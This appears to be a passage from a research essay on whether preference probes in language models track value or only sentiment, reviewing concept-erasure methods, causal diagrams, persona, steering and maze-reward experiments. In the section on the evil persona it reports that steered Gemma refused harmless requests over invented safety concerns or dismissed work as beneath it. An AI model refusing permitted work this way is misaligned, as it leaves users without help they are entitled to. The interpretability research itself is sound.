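| v | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5t + 0.5v | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.9t + 0.1v | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| t | 0.80 | nothing left |

After erasure, each of the first three scores is a multiple of v − 0.8t, and correlation doesn't depend on the size of the multiple. With real data, noise would obscure the little that remained of a probe that was nine tenths tone. Even so, the drop in correlation is a poor measure of how much a probe relies on tone.

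For a probe refitted by least squares, a researcher can work out the result without erasing anything. Let R be the original probe's correlation with the utilities, and r the utilities' correlation with tone as a linear probe decodes it from the same activations. With plenty of data and no ridge penalty, the refitted probe's correlation is

√(R² − r²)

Gemma's 0.87 would become 0.71 if r were 0.5, 0.52 if it were 0.7, and 0.34 if it were 0.8. The formula gives the same values regardless of why tone and utility are correlated. Erasing sentiment and refitting the probe tests whether the full activation predicts utilities better than decoded tone does, just as comparing the probe with a sentiment baseline does.

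The correlation falls less if tone is also regressed out of the utilities, which gives a partial correlation. In the example above, the partial correlation is 1 because score and utility lose the same 64%. But measured utilities contain noise. If a perfect value probe correlated at 0.87 with them, the partial correlation would be 0.73, because the regression removes most of the value and none of the noise.

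### Four causal structures

Tone and value can be correlated for several reasons, and the interpretation of what remains after erasing sentiment depends on which reason applies. In the diagrams below, arrows point from cause to effect.

Tone may drive both the probe's score and the choice:

probe score ← tone → choice

A model might choose requests with friendly adjectives over neutrally worded ones, whatever the task, while the probe detects the same adjectives. Tone is then an ordinary confound. Regressing it out correctly reduces the correlation between the probe's score and the model's choice to zero, because only tone connects them.

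Value may shape tone:

value → tone, value → probe score, value → choice

Regressing out tone can understate how well a probe tracks value when value affects the tone measurement, because the regression also removes the part of value that tone reflects. A model can't change the wording of a prompt that a user has already written. But value would affect measured tone if researchers had the model rewrite each request before they rated it, and the model made the requests it likes sound warmer. Value may also affect tone readings taken from the model's own activations. The same understatement can occur when a property of the task affects both tone and value. Bribery, for example, makes a request's wording grim and its value low, without either affecting the other.

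Tone may change what the model values:

tone → value → choice, value → probe score

A warmly worded request to check a tax form might raise the value that the model places on checking it. Berg and Kaiser's finding that text alone affected later choices is consistent with this. If so, erasing sentiment also erases the value that the wording produced, and leaves only the value that comes from other sources, such as the subject or the difficulty. That remainder is the right quantity for testing whether the model has preferences that wording does not produce, but not for testing whether the probe detects value, because some of the value has been erased.

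Finally, one representation may serve both:

shared representation → tone reading, shared representation → probe score, shared representation → choice

Lu and colleagues' shared valence axis would be a case of this. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traces how a language model makes decisions involving pain and pleasure, may be another. Subtracting the average activation for pain from the average for pleasure gave an axis that correlated with the scores behind the model's decision at 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the part of the network. The correlation alone does not establish that valence and value share a single representation, since a separate value signal that rises and falls with valence would also produce it. If they do share one, regressing out tone also removes the value signal.

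With perfect measurements, the correlation falls to zero if tone drives both score and choice, or if one representation serves both. In the example, it falls to 0.6 if value shapes tone, or if tone changes value. Erasure can distinguish the first pair of structures from the second, but it can't distinguish the two structures within each pair. More activations from the same prompts would only estimate the same correlations more precisely, and correlations don't show the direction of causation. Outside knowledge can help a little. For example, if people wrote the prompts and other people rated their tone, the model's values did not cause the tone.

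This ambiguity affects published probes. Williams describes work by Ren and colleagues (2026), who collected models' preferences about conversations that included distressed users, jailbreak attempts and creative collaboration. Linear probes predicted the preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. Ren and colleagues concluded that this "experienced utility" is "not merely an artifact of output text". But distress and hostility also make a conversation sound negative, so a probe could reach 82.9% accuracy under any of the four structures.

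### Damage to classifiers that never used the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that removing a concept can ruin a classifier that doesn't use it. One of their classifiers predicted whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so they treated negation as the unwanted concept. They trained the classifier only on examples with the same negation label, so it could not learn to rely on negation. Then they kept it fixed and applied iterative nullspace projection, using data in which negation and contradiction were correlated.

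A good removal method should have left this classifier unchanged, but its accuracy fell to chance at every correlation strength tested. On two similar tasks with tweets, where the unwanted concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

They trace the problem to the classifier that the method trains to find the concept. Even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy, the classifier may also give some weight to features of the main task. This is because training favours a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples, and correlated features can widen it. The direction the classifier finds then partly reflects the main task. Projecting out that direction mixes the two sets of features, and further rounds delete more of both.

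Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and sentence length was the unwanted concept. Kumar and colleagues could change a sentence's length and observe the effect. When length and number words agreed 80% of the time, by the time accuracy first dropped, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. In all these cases, amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that the classifier used the concept.

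Ravfogel, who co-developed iterative nullspace projection, agreed in a forum comment that such constructions exist but maintained that the methods work in practice. LEACE avoids the slanted classifier, but the correlation between tone and value still affects it. If an activation has the two coordinates (t, v) from the first example, LEACE turns it into (0, v − 0.8t). A fixed probe that read only v now outputs v − 0.8t, which depends on tone, so it scores a pleasant task below an equally valued unpleasant one.

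### Preserving the covariance with utility

More recent work tries to preserve useful information while removing a concept. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out that existing methods can remove an unwanted concept but often also degrade useful signals.

Their own method, SPLINCE, multiplies the activations by a matrix P that satisfies two conditions:

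P Sxz = 0 and P Sxy = Sxy

Sxz again holds the covariances between each coordinate and the unwanted concept, and Sxy holds those between each coordinate and the target. The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second keeps the covariance with the target unchanged. Of all the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least. Like LEACE, it moves each activation parallel to Sxz, but onto a subspace that contains Sxy.

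In the example with coordinates t and v, Sxz is (1, 0.8) and Sxy is (0.8, 1), and SPLINCE produces

(0.8, 1) × (v − 0.8t) / 0.36

After SPLINCE, the second coordinate again has a covariance of 1 with value, up from 0.36 after LEACE. But SPLINCE raises the covariance only by multiplying what the erasure left by 2.8. This rescaling cannot recover the deleted information, so the correlation with value is still 0.6.

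Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear probe refitted without a regularization penalty makes the same predictions whichever covariance the edit preserved, because the edits delete the same direction. SPLINCE is useful when the probe stays fixed, when the edited activations go back into the model, or when a ridge penalty discourages the large weights needed to use a faint signal.

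Even in those cases, SPLINCE is hard to use for testing a preference probe, because someone has to specify the target, and the obvious choice is the utilities. Suppose Gemma's utilities were equal to 0.8 × tone + 0.6 × prompt length, with tone and length uncorrelated, and that it had no separate representation of value. SPLINCE would delete tone and then stretch the length signal until every coordinate, including the one that used to hold tone, had its original covariance with utility. The preserved covariance would not be evidence that Gemma represents value, because the method guarantees it.

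If utilities depended on tone alone, Sxy would point along Sxz and no matrix could satisfy both conditions. If anything else in the activations correlates with utility, even weakly, a matrix can satisfy both. When an employer wants to hide gender and keep profession, profession is clearly legitimate information, but with a preference probe, the dispute is about whether the covariance with utility comes from value or from tone.

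### The limits of perfect erasure

Non-linear erasers such as MANCE, which aim to hide a concept from neural networks as well, can make the loss worse. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, calculated how much can survive if the erased activation Z contains no information at all about a concept A. If X is the original activation, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

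After erasure, the representation Z can keep at most as much information about the original activation as remains uncertain once the concept is known. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that each belongs to only one class. Under these assumptions, erasing a balanced yes-or-no concept removes at least one bit of information about the activation. Losing one bit can matter even when the activation has thousands of entries, because a yes-or-no judgement of value is also only one bit.

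Suppose that tone and value are both yes-or-no properties, each evenly split, and that the model likes 90% of the pleasant tasks and 10% of the unpleasant ones, which again gives a correlation of 0.8. If Z is independent of tone, any guess based on Z must be "liked" equally often for pleasant and unpleasant tasks. The best possible guess is then right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, even if value was perfectly readable before the erasure. LEACE does much less damage here. With tone and value coded as +1 or −1, it leaves v − 0.8t. This has a correlation of only 0.6 with value, but its sign still identifies value without error. A non-linear probe can recover tone from it as well.

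The bound also applies to the total amount of information kept, whatever it is about. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show how to reach it when the classes have the same set of probabilities, possibly in a different order. Their eraser matches activations across classes that are equally probable within their own class, and gives matched activations the same output. In the example, 90% of pleasant tasks are liked and 90% of unpleasant tasks are disliked. If the activation records only tone and value, these two common cases get one output and the two rare cases get the other. Z then records only whether tone and value agree. This is 0.47 bits of information, the most any perfect eraser could keep, but it includes no information about value.

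On synthetic data, their method reached the bound while removing the concept completely. LEACE and iterative nullspace projection kept a lot of information but left the concept recoverable, and two earlier non-linear methods erased the concept but lost most of the rest. When the team removed religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments, predictions of the comments' toxicity became only slightly worse. Religion and toxicity are probably much less closely related than tone and value.

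### Containment and stability

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, proposed two measures of collateral damage. They split each activation into the part that an eraser removes and the part that it leaves, and ask how much each part reveals about the model's next word to someone who already knows the concept. Call this the non-concept information. Then

containment = 1 − (non-concept information in the removed part / total non-concept information)

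stability = non-concept information in the remaining part / total non-concept information

A perfect eraser scores 1 on both.

To keep correlations from distorting the measures, Guerner and colleagues combine the removed part from one text with the remaining part from another. In their example, a language model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so the verb reveals the grammatical number. No eraser could hide number completely without also deleting the verb. With the parts recombined, the measures can count the eraser as successful for finding the right direction even though the verb still predicts the number.

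One study applied LEACE to GPT-2 and Llama 2 for two grammatical concepts and for sentiment about food, service, noise and ambiance in restaurant reviews. Each review ended with a prompt such as "The food was". Averaged over all the concepts and models, containment was 0.77 and stability was 0.83. Stability was about 1 for whether English verbs were singular or plural, but mostly between 0.7 and 0.85 for the sentiment concepts, and only 0.60 in one case. Removing a single sentiment direction therefore also removed a good deal of other information.

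For preferences, researchers could apply both measures to the model's choice instead of the next word. High stability would then mean that the erased activation still separates liked from disliked tasks of the same tone. But because both measures hold tone fixed, neither can detect the loss of the part of value that tone predicts. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, LEACE subtracts something that depends only on t, leaving v − 0.8t, so anyone who knows t can recover v exactly. LEACE would therefore score 1 on both measures even though the probe's correlation with value would fall from 1 to 0.6. A low score is evidence of needless damage, but a high score does not help researchers interpret the fall in correlation.

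### Checks for over-removal

An interference score estimates how much value information is at risk. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, define it as the relative fall in how well a probe recovers one concept after LEACE has erased another:

interference = 1 − (recoverability after erasure / recoverability before)

Recoverability is a probe's improvement over the best constant guess. In the example, erasing tone lowers the recoverability of value from 1 to 0.36, so interference is 0.64. For a linear probe judged by squared error, interference equals r² / R², with r and R as before. Interference therefore indicates that tone and value overlap, but it doesn't show whether the lost information was tone or value.

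Pont and Garth also tried to disentangle the unwanted concept from the task before erasing it. On average across datasets and erasure methods, this raised accuracy by about 22 points on the group of examples where accuracy was lowest, and left a similar amount of the concept behind. But their method has the same drawback here as SPLINCE, because using it requires knowing which information to protect.

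Measuring leakage within groups of test tasks that have equal utility can show the direction of an error. If the probe's score rises with tone within a group, the score still contains tone that utility does not account for. If it falls, the erasure has probably removed too much, because v − 0.8t falls as tone rises when value is fixed.

Noise in the measured utilities complicates the first of these readings. Among tasks with the same measured utility, the more pleasant ones tend to have a higher true value, so even a perfect value probe will score them higher. If the utilities had a reliability of 0.95, the partial correlation between the probe's score and tone would still be 0.29 before erasure. After erasure it would be −0.90, which would be hard to attribute to noise.

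Researchers can test whether a probe detects tone instead of value without erasing anything, by using tasks on which the two disagree. Kumar and colleagues sort examples into four groups by crossing the two labels, then measure accuracy on the groups that go against the usual correlation. For preferences, these are pleasant tasks that the model dislikes and unpleasant tasks that it likes. If tone and value agree for 90% of tasks, a probe that detects only tone will classify 90% of all tasks correctly but none of the disagreeing ones. A value probe will be equally accurate whether or not tone and value agree.

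To turn this into a score, Kumar and colleagues compare a classifier with a clean one that they trained on examples with a single concept label:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on disagreeing examples / the clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

A clean preference probe could be trained on tasks with a neutral tone. If it classified 80% of the disagreeing tasks correctly and the ordinary probe classified 60%, the score would be 0.25. The clean probe is also a good test of the eraser, because if it gives pleasant tasks lower scores after the erasure than before, the eraser caused the change.

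Tasks where sentiment and Gemma's preference disagree are scarce. A test set of 1,000 tasks with 90% agreement would contain about 100. These tasks may also be unusual in other ways. For example, most of the unpleasant tasks that Gemma likes could be sad fiction, and a probe could get those right just by detecting fiction. A researcher should therefore look for disagreements within several topics.

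Another check is to erase a neutral feature that correlates with utility as strongly as tone does. This could be prompt length, in a set of tasks chosen to produce that correlation. For a refitted linear probe, we can predict the result without running the test. If the activations encode length and tone equally well, √(R² − r²) is the same for both, so erasing either one lowers the probe's accuracy by the same amount. This at least shows that a fall of that size is not specific to tone.

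The comparison is more informative if researchers put the edited activations back into the model and record its choices. If erasing tone changes many more choices than erasing length, their equal correlations with utility can't explain the difference. Researchers would first have to confirm that the neutral edit affects the concept it targets. Berg and Kaiser did this for steering when they compared valence with indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow directions. Instead of asking the model which zone it would choose, they asked about its surroundings, their scale or their pace, and in most cases steering moved the answer towards the intended concept. For erasure, researchers could ask the edited model which of two prompts is longer. If it still answers correctly, unchanged choices may only mean that the edit didn't remove the information about length.

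## Tests that change what the model values instead of erasing tone

Erasing sentiment gives ambiguous results mainly because tone and value are correlated in ordinary tasks. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by writing tasks in which the two are uncorrelated, or by changing what the model values while keeping the task's text the same.

### Crossing tone with content

In the simplest design, a researcher picks some content that the model likes and some that it dislikes, and words each kind both pleasantly and unpleasantly:

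| | Pleasant wording | Unpleasant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Content the model likes | "Here's a lovely geometry puzzle" | "This wretched geometry problem is ruining my week" |
| Content the model dislikes | "Write a joyful post claiming our vitamins reverse ageing" | "Write a grim post claiming you'll age horribly without our vitamins" |

With equally many prompts in each cell, tone and content have a correlation of zero, so separating them costs no information about value. The most useful comparison is between the wretched geometry problem and the joyful false claim. A researcher would record which one the model chooses, then score both with the preference probe and with a sentiment probe fitted to the same activations:

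| Hypothesis | Model chooses | Preference probe favours | Sentiment probe favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment-only | Geometry | False claim | False claim |
| Correlated-value | Geometry | Geometry | False claim |
| Shared-representation (strict version) | Either | The chosen task | The chosen task |

Comparing all four cells shows how strongly each factor affects the probe. Suppose the average scores, with pleasant wording listed first, are 2.5 and 1.5 for the liked content and −1.5 and −2.5 for the disliked content. Changing the content then shifts the score by 4 points, and changing the wording shifts it by 1.

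That one point is not necessarily an error, because pleasant wording can make a model more willing to do a task. The researcher should therefore measure utilities for the reworded tasks too. The probe is giving tone too much weight only if wording affects the probe's score more than it affects the utilities.

Some combinations of task and tone are hard to write. A request for help with bribery stays grim however politely the user phrases it, and heavy rewording may change the task itself. This is a reason to keep the task fixed and change the model's preferences instead.

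### The same tasks under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues used persona prompts, including the evil persona mentioned earlier, to change what Gemma values. They paired 500 harmful requests with benign rewrites on the same topics and gave Gemma a ready-made reply that carried out each request. They then read the preference vector's score at the end of the reply and subtracted the benign score from the harmful one. For comparison, they did the same with the probe on the text encoder.

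| Harmful score minus benign score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder probe | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The evil persona's prompt has its own tone, but it comes before both the harmful and the benign requests, so if that tone shifted all the scores equally, the shift would cancel out in the subtraction.

The negative sign of the encoder's result is only partly reassuring, because its gap still shrank by 2.2 points, compared with a shift of 5.7 points on Gemma. A substantial part of that shift may therefore come from information that any good text encoder picks up. In another test, the encoder probe's usual ranking of true and false statements reversed when the prompt told the model to lie.

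The reversal for harmful requests also appears only on Gemma, at the end of the assistant's reply. At the end of the user's message, where Gilg and colleagues had trained the probe, the gap narrowed but did not change sign, and the same was true at both positions on Qwen. Narrowing is weak evidence, because a prompt for "Aura", a persona that claims to have subjective experience, also narrowed the gap.

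On ordinary tasks, Gemma's utilities as the evil persona correlated at −0.146 with its utilities as the default assistant. The probe was trained only on the assistant's choices, but its scores on the evil persona's activations still correlated at +0.243 with that persona's utilities. If the probe had detected only the tone of the tasks, its scores would have barely changed with the persona, and their correlation with the evil persona's utilities should have been negative. But a correlation of +0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance, so the probe's scores miss much of what the evil persona prefers.

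These tests are strong evidence that the probe detects more than the tone of the task. The probe could still be detecting an internal positive–negative signal, because an evil persona may well represent harm as good. Williams raises the related possibility that apparent mental states belong to a character the model is playing. In that case, the probe could be detecting what the model expects an evil character to enjoy, which is closer to described emotion than to the model's own valuation.

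A sentiment probe on the same activations would help. If it still scored the harmful replies as negative while the preference vector scored them as positive, Gemma would have two separate signals. If the sentiment probe also scored them as positive, the shared-representation hypothesis would become more plausible.

Steering examples from Gilg and colleagues also hint that the preference vector is not simply cheerfulness. Strong negative steering made Gemma refuse harmless requests because of invented safety concerns. Strong positive steering made it turn down work as beneath it, which does not sound cheerful. These are only a few selected examples, and a systematic test would rate the tone of many steered replies.

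### Changing one preference at a time

A persona prompt changes many preferences at once, but Gilg and colleagues also used short instructions about a single subject, such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese". For tasks on that subject, changes in the probe's scores correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The correlation is probably this high partly because it combines instructions that raise a preference with instructions that lower it, so a probe that got only the direction right would already do well.

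"Hate" is also a negative word, so the instruction changes the tone of the prompt along with the preference. A better version has two opposing instructions:

- "You love cheese; you find math tedious."
- "You love math; you find cheese tedious."

Both instructions contain the same words, so their overall tone is about the same. The model then receives a task that combines the two subjects, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. Neither instruction specifies which preference takes priority. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's output correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88. This is close to a crossed design, although it crosses two preferences rather than tone and preference.

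The smallest edit changed only the last sentence of the persona's ten-sentence biography, which read either "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" or "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull". The team compared the two versions on 50 tasks, one of which matched the interest. The probe ranked that task first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Random rankings would put it first about once in 50 comparisons.

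If the probe had responded only to the biography's overall tone, all 50 tasks would have shifted together and the matching task would not have stood out. But a purely descriptive probe could also respond to the edit, contrary to what Gilg and colleagues argue, because a text encoder could represent the fact that the prompt calls a task's subject dull. Language models also copy sentiment from emotional words to names and other tokens, so "painfully dull" could attach a negative tone to later mentions of TED talks.

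Two more biographies would help separate attached tone from preference. One would state the preference in neutral words, as in "You pick tasks about TED talks whenever you can". The other would keep the emotional words but attribute the opinion to someone else, as in "Your neighbour finds TED talks painfully dull". If the first biography changes the model's choices much more than the second, a preference probe should show the same difference.

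### Rewards in a neutral maze

Training can give a model new goals without any emotional language. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and several other models to navigate a text-based maze. Each tile was one of three emoji (a card index, a ruler or a receipt), chosen because they have no positive or negative associations. One emoji gave a reward, another gave a penalty, and the third gave a very small penalty per step. The main effects remained when the team swapped which emoji gave the reward.

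They then computed a reward vector by averaging the model's activations for moves that ended on the rewarded emoji and subtracting the average for all other moves. They built a punishment vector in the same way. At some layers, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as if good and bad outcomes were the ends of one axis.

Some of this opposition comes from the method, because punished moves are part of the baseline for the reward vector and vice versa. If the three kinds of moves were equally far apart and the baselines weighted them equally, the cosine between the vectors would already be −0.5. When Li, Chen and colleagues repeated the training in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026), the lowest cosine at any layer fell from −0.57 to −0.95. Training therefore seems to have added a good deal of opposition at that layer, but the average over all layers was only −0.13 even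 after training.

This axis's weak alignment with emotional valence is more relevant. Williams reports that the reward vector fell on the positive side of the main valence component of a set of emotion vectors, and the punishment vector fell on the negative side. Vectors extracted the same way before training did not show this split. The cosine between the reward–punishment axis and the valence component was only 0.12. That is larger than expected for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the valence component accounts for just 1.4% of the axis's squared length.

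When Han and colleagues added the reward vector to the activations, the model answered questions about itself more positively, was more confident in its factual answers, and complied with more requests. The punishment vector had the opposite effects and could trap the model in loops of self-doubt. Both vectors also worked in models that had never encountered the maze. The team concluded that training had used an existing estimate of how well or badly the model is doing relative to its goals, which they call functional welfare. According to the conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, most of the effects remain when supervised fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning, so these do not depend on the reward signal.

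The maze text has almost no tone, yet the good–bad direction that the team extracted from it affects the tone of what the model writes. This weakens the sentiment objection in one respect, since a value direction could overlap with sentiment because value influences tone, even if the direction doesn't detect tone.

The study does not show that preference probes find the same direction. Han and colleagues took their vectors from moves that led directly to a reward or penalty, and Williams points out that the study reports no separate values for the options at each step. The model may represent success and failure along this axis but use something else to compare two tasks. Extracting both directions from one model and calculating their cosine similarity would be an easy first check.

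### The same outcome through different histories

Li and colleagues tested what a good–bad direction from a maze responds to. In each run, the model makes fifteen moves, and at a fixed point an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In half the runs, the model receives a message three steps earlier identifying the tile. This message gives the model advance information without changing the outcome.

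After the wind, the model receives a report of the points it gained or lost, written either as a number (+15 or −15) or in words. The team subtracted the average activation after bad outcomes from the average after good ones, then tested how well the resulting direction separated new good and bad outcomes. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. The share of the signal that survives a change of conditions is

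retained share = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

For Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted to numeric reports scored 0.670 on new numeric reports and 0.648 on verbal ones, so it retained 87% of its margin above 0.5 (0.148 / 0.170). A direction fitted to announced outcomes fell from 0.830 to 0.580 on unannounced ones, retaining only 24% of its margin.

| Model | Number to sentence | Announced to unannounced |
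|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.97 | 0.40 |

Gemma's 1.61 is a ratio of two weak signals and shouldn't be taken literally. Transfer from sentences to numbers was less complete, at 0.37 for Gemma and 0.64 to 0.88 for the others.

The second column probably overstates how much history matters, because unannounced outcomes are harder to decode with any direction. In Qwen3-4B, even a direction fitted to unannounced outcomes reached only 0.670 on them. Relative to that direction, the announced direction retains about 47% of the available signal, and about 80% after maze training.

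A second experiment supports the dependence on history more directly. Li and colleagues took finished transcripts from Qwen3-4B and replaced the announcement with the one from the opposite outcome, leaving everything else unchanged. This eliminated the average difference between good and bad outcomes one turn after the wind. Swapping the report of where the model had landed removed only 18% of it. But the landing report gave only coordinates here, so the announcement stated the outcome more plainly.

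Announcing a bad outcome changed about 41% of Qwen3-4B's moves before the wind, and announcing a good one changed about 24%. Adding a shift along the good–bad direction, as large as the one a bad announcement produces, changed 3.8% of moves, while random directions changed at most 1%. Removing the direction left the effect of the announcement almost intact. The measure of how much moves differed between good and bad announcements fell from 0.313 to 0.303.

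The direction can thus influence behaviour while contributing little to the model's normal response. Similarly, removing Gemma's preference vector left its choices almost unchanged. The removal covered only one layer and the token at which the model decides, so the model could still have used information about the announcement from other tokens or layers. Removing outcome directions at three layers reduced the announcement's effect by 2% in the original model and by 19% after maze training. Training also made the direction much better at predicting future points. In runs where the landing report gave only coordinates, its share of the explained variance in the remaining score rose from about 3% to 38%. These changes come from a single training run.

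Neither form of score report contains emotional words, so the transfer between them is good evidence that the direction is not tied to tone or particular wording. But the direction is not a pure measure of how good the outcome is, since the same outcome gets a different value along it depending on how the model learned of the outcome. Li and colleagues note that this is compatible with theories on which valence depends on expectations. An expected loss and a sudden one may differ in valence even if the same number of points is lost.

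Preference probes need a similar check, because a preference can come from a prompt or from training. Gilg and colleagues tested both. They used eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to have particular characters. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all eleven better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. On Qwen-3.5-122B, however, a probe trained on the default assistant essentially did not transfer to a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. A probe that predicts prompted preferences may therefore fail to predict preferences that come from training.

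### Valence injected behind identical text

Berg and Kaiser changed the model's activations while keeping every visible word the same. In their fixed-text experiment, the model first wrote twelve short passages without steering, six about each of two meaningless zones. They then ran the finished conversation through the model again, adding the valence direction only during the turns about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model would continue in, so it could affect that choice only through the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results that later tokens use.

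They measured the choice as

margin = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

and subtracted the margin for the same conversation processed without steering. In one example from OLMo-2-32B, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with full positive steering. The odds in favour of the zone went from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, although the two conversations were identical word for word.

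Several checks make it less likely that steering just disrupted the model:

- Effects of 24 random directions were much smaller and centred near zero in OLMo.
- When the team asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect changed sign in every model that had shown it originally.
- Negative steering could make a model turn against a zone that its own text described in more positive terms.
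- Most models could still repeat their earlier passages accurately, so they had not simply forgotten what each zone was like.

In one version, the steered turns contained no written descriptions, only the zone's name and an empty reply. The valence direction still had a larger effect than any of the 24 random directions in every model except Gemma-3-27B.

If valence were only the tone of the visible text, none of this could happen. A model can carry a positive or negative signal that no rating of the text would detect but that still affects its choices. The experiment does not show how often this happens without steering, since ordinary prompts with the same tone may not leave different traces.

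The results come closer to supporting the subtler version of the sentiment objection than to rebutting it. Berg and Kaiser built their direction from emotional passages, so it may well be an internal sentiment direction. Its effect on choice makes it more plausible that a preference probe could work by detecting such a signal. But they did not test a preference probe, and the effect was not robust on Gemma.

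The signal also seems to be tied to the zone rather than to whoever visited it. The team rewrote the passages so that a person named Maya visited the zones. Steering during Maya's visits affected the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models. It also affected the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The signal therefore looks more like a general judgement that the zone is good or bad, which is still a kind of value, than a record of the model's own feelings.

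A model can represent valence before its choices depend on it. OLMo is an example, and its developers released versions from several stages of training. The valence directions from the base model and the final chat model have a cosine above 0.99, yet steering had almost no effect on the base model's choices. The effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Finding a sentiment direction in a model therefore does not show that the model's preferences depend on it.

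Berg and Kaiser suggest extending the fixed-text design from zones to real tasks. A model could process the same two task descriptions several times, with a sentiment direction added to one description in some runs and a preference vector in others. With the steering off, the model would then say how pleasant each description sounds and choose which task to do. If the sentiment direction mainly changed the tone judgements and the preference vector mainly changed the choices, the two representations would be separate in the sense that matters for the objection. If each changed both equally, the result would favour the shared-representation hypothesis.
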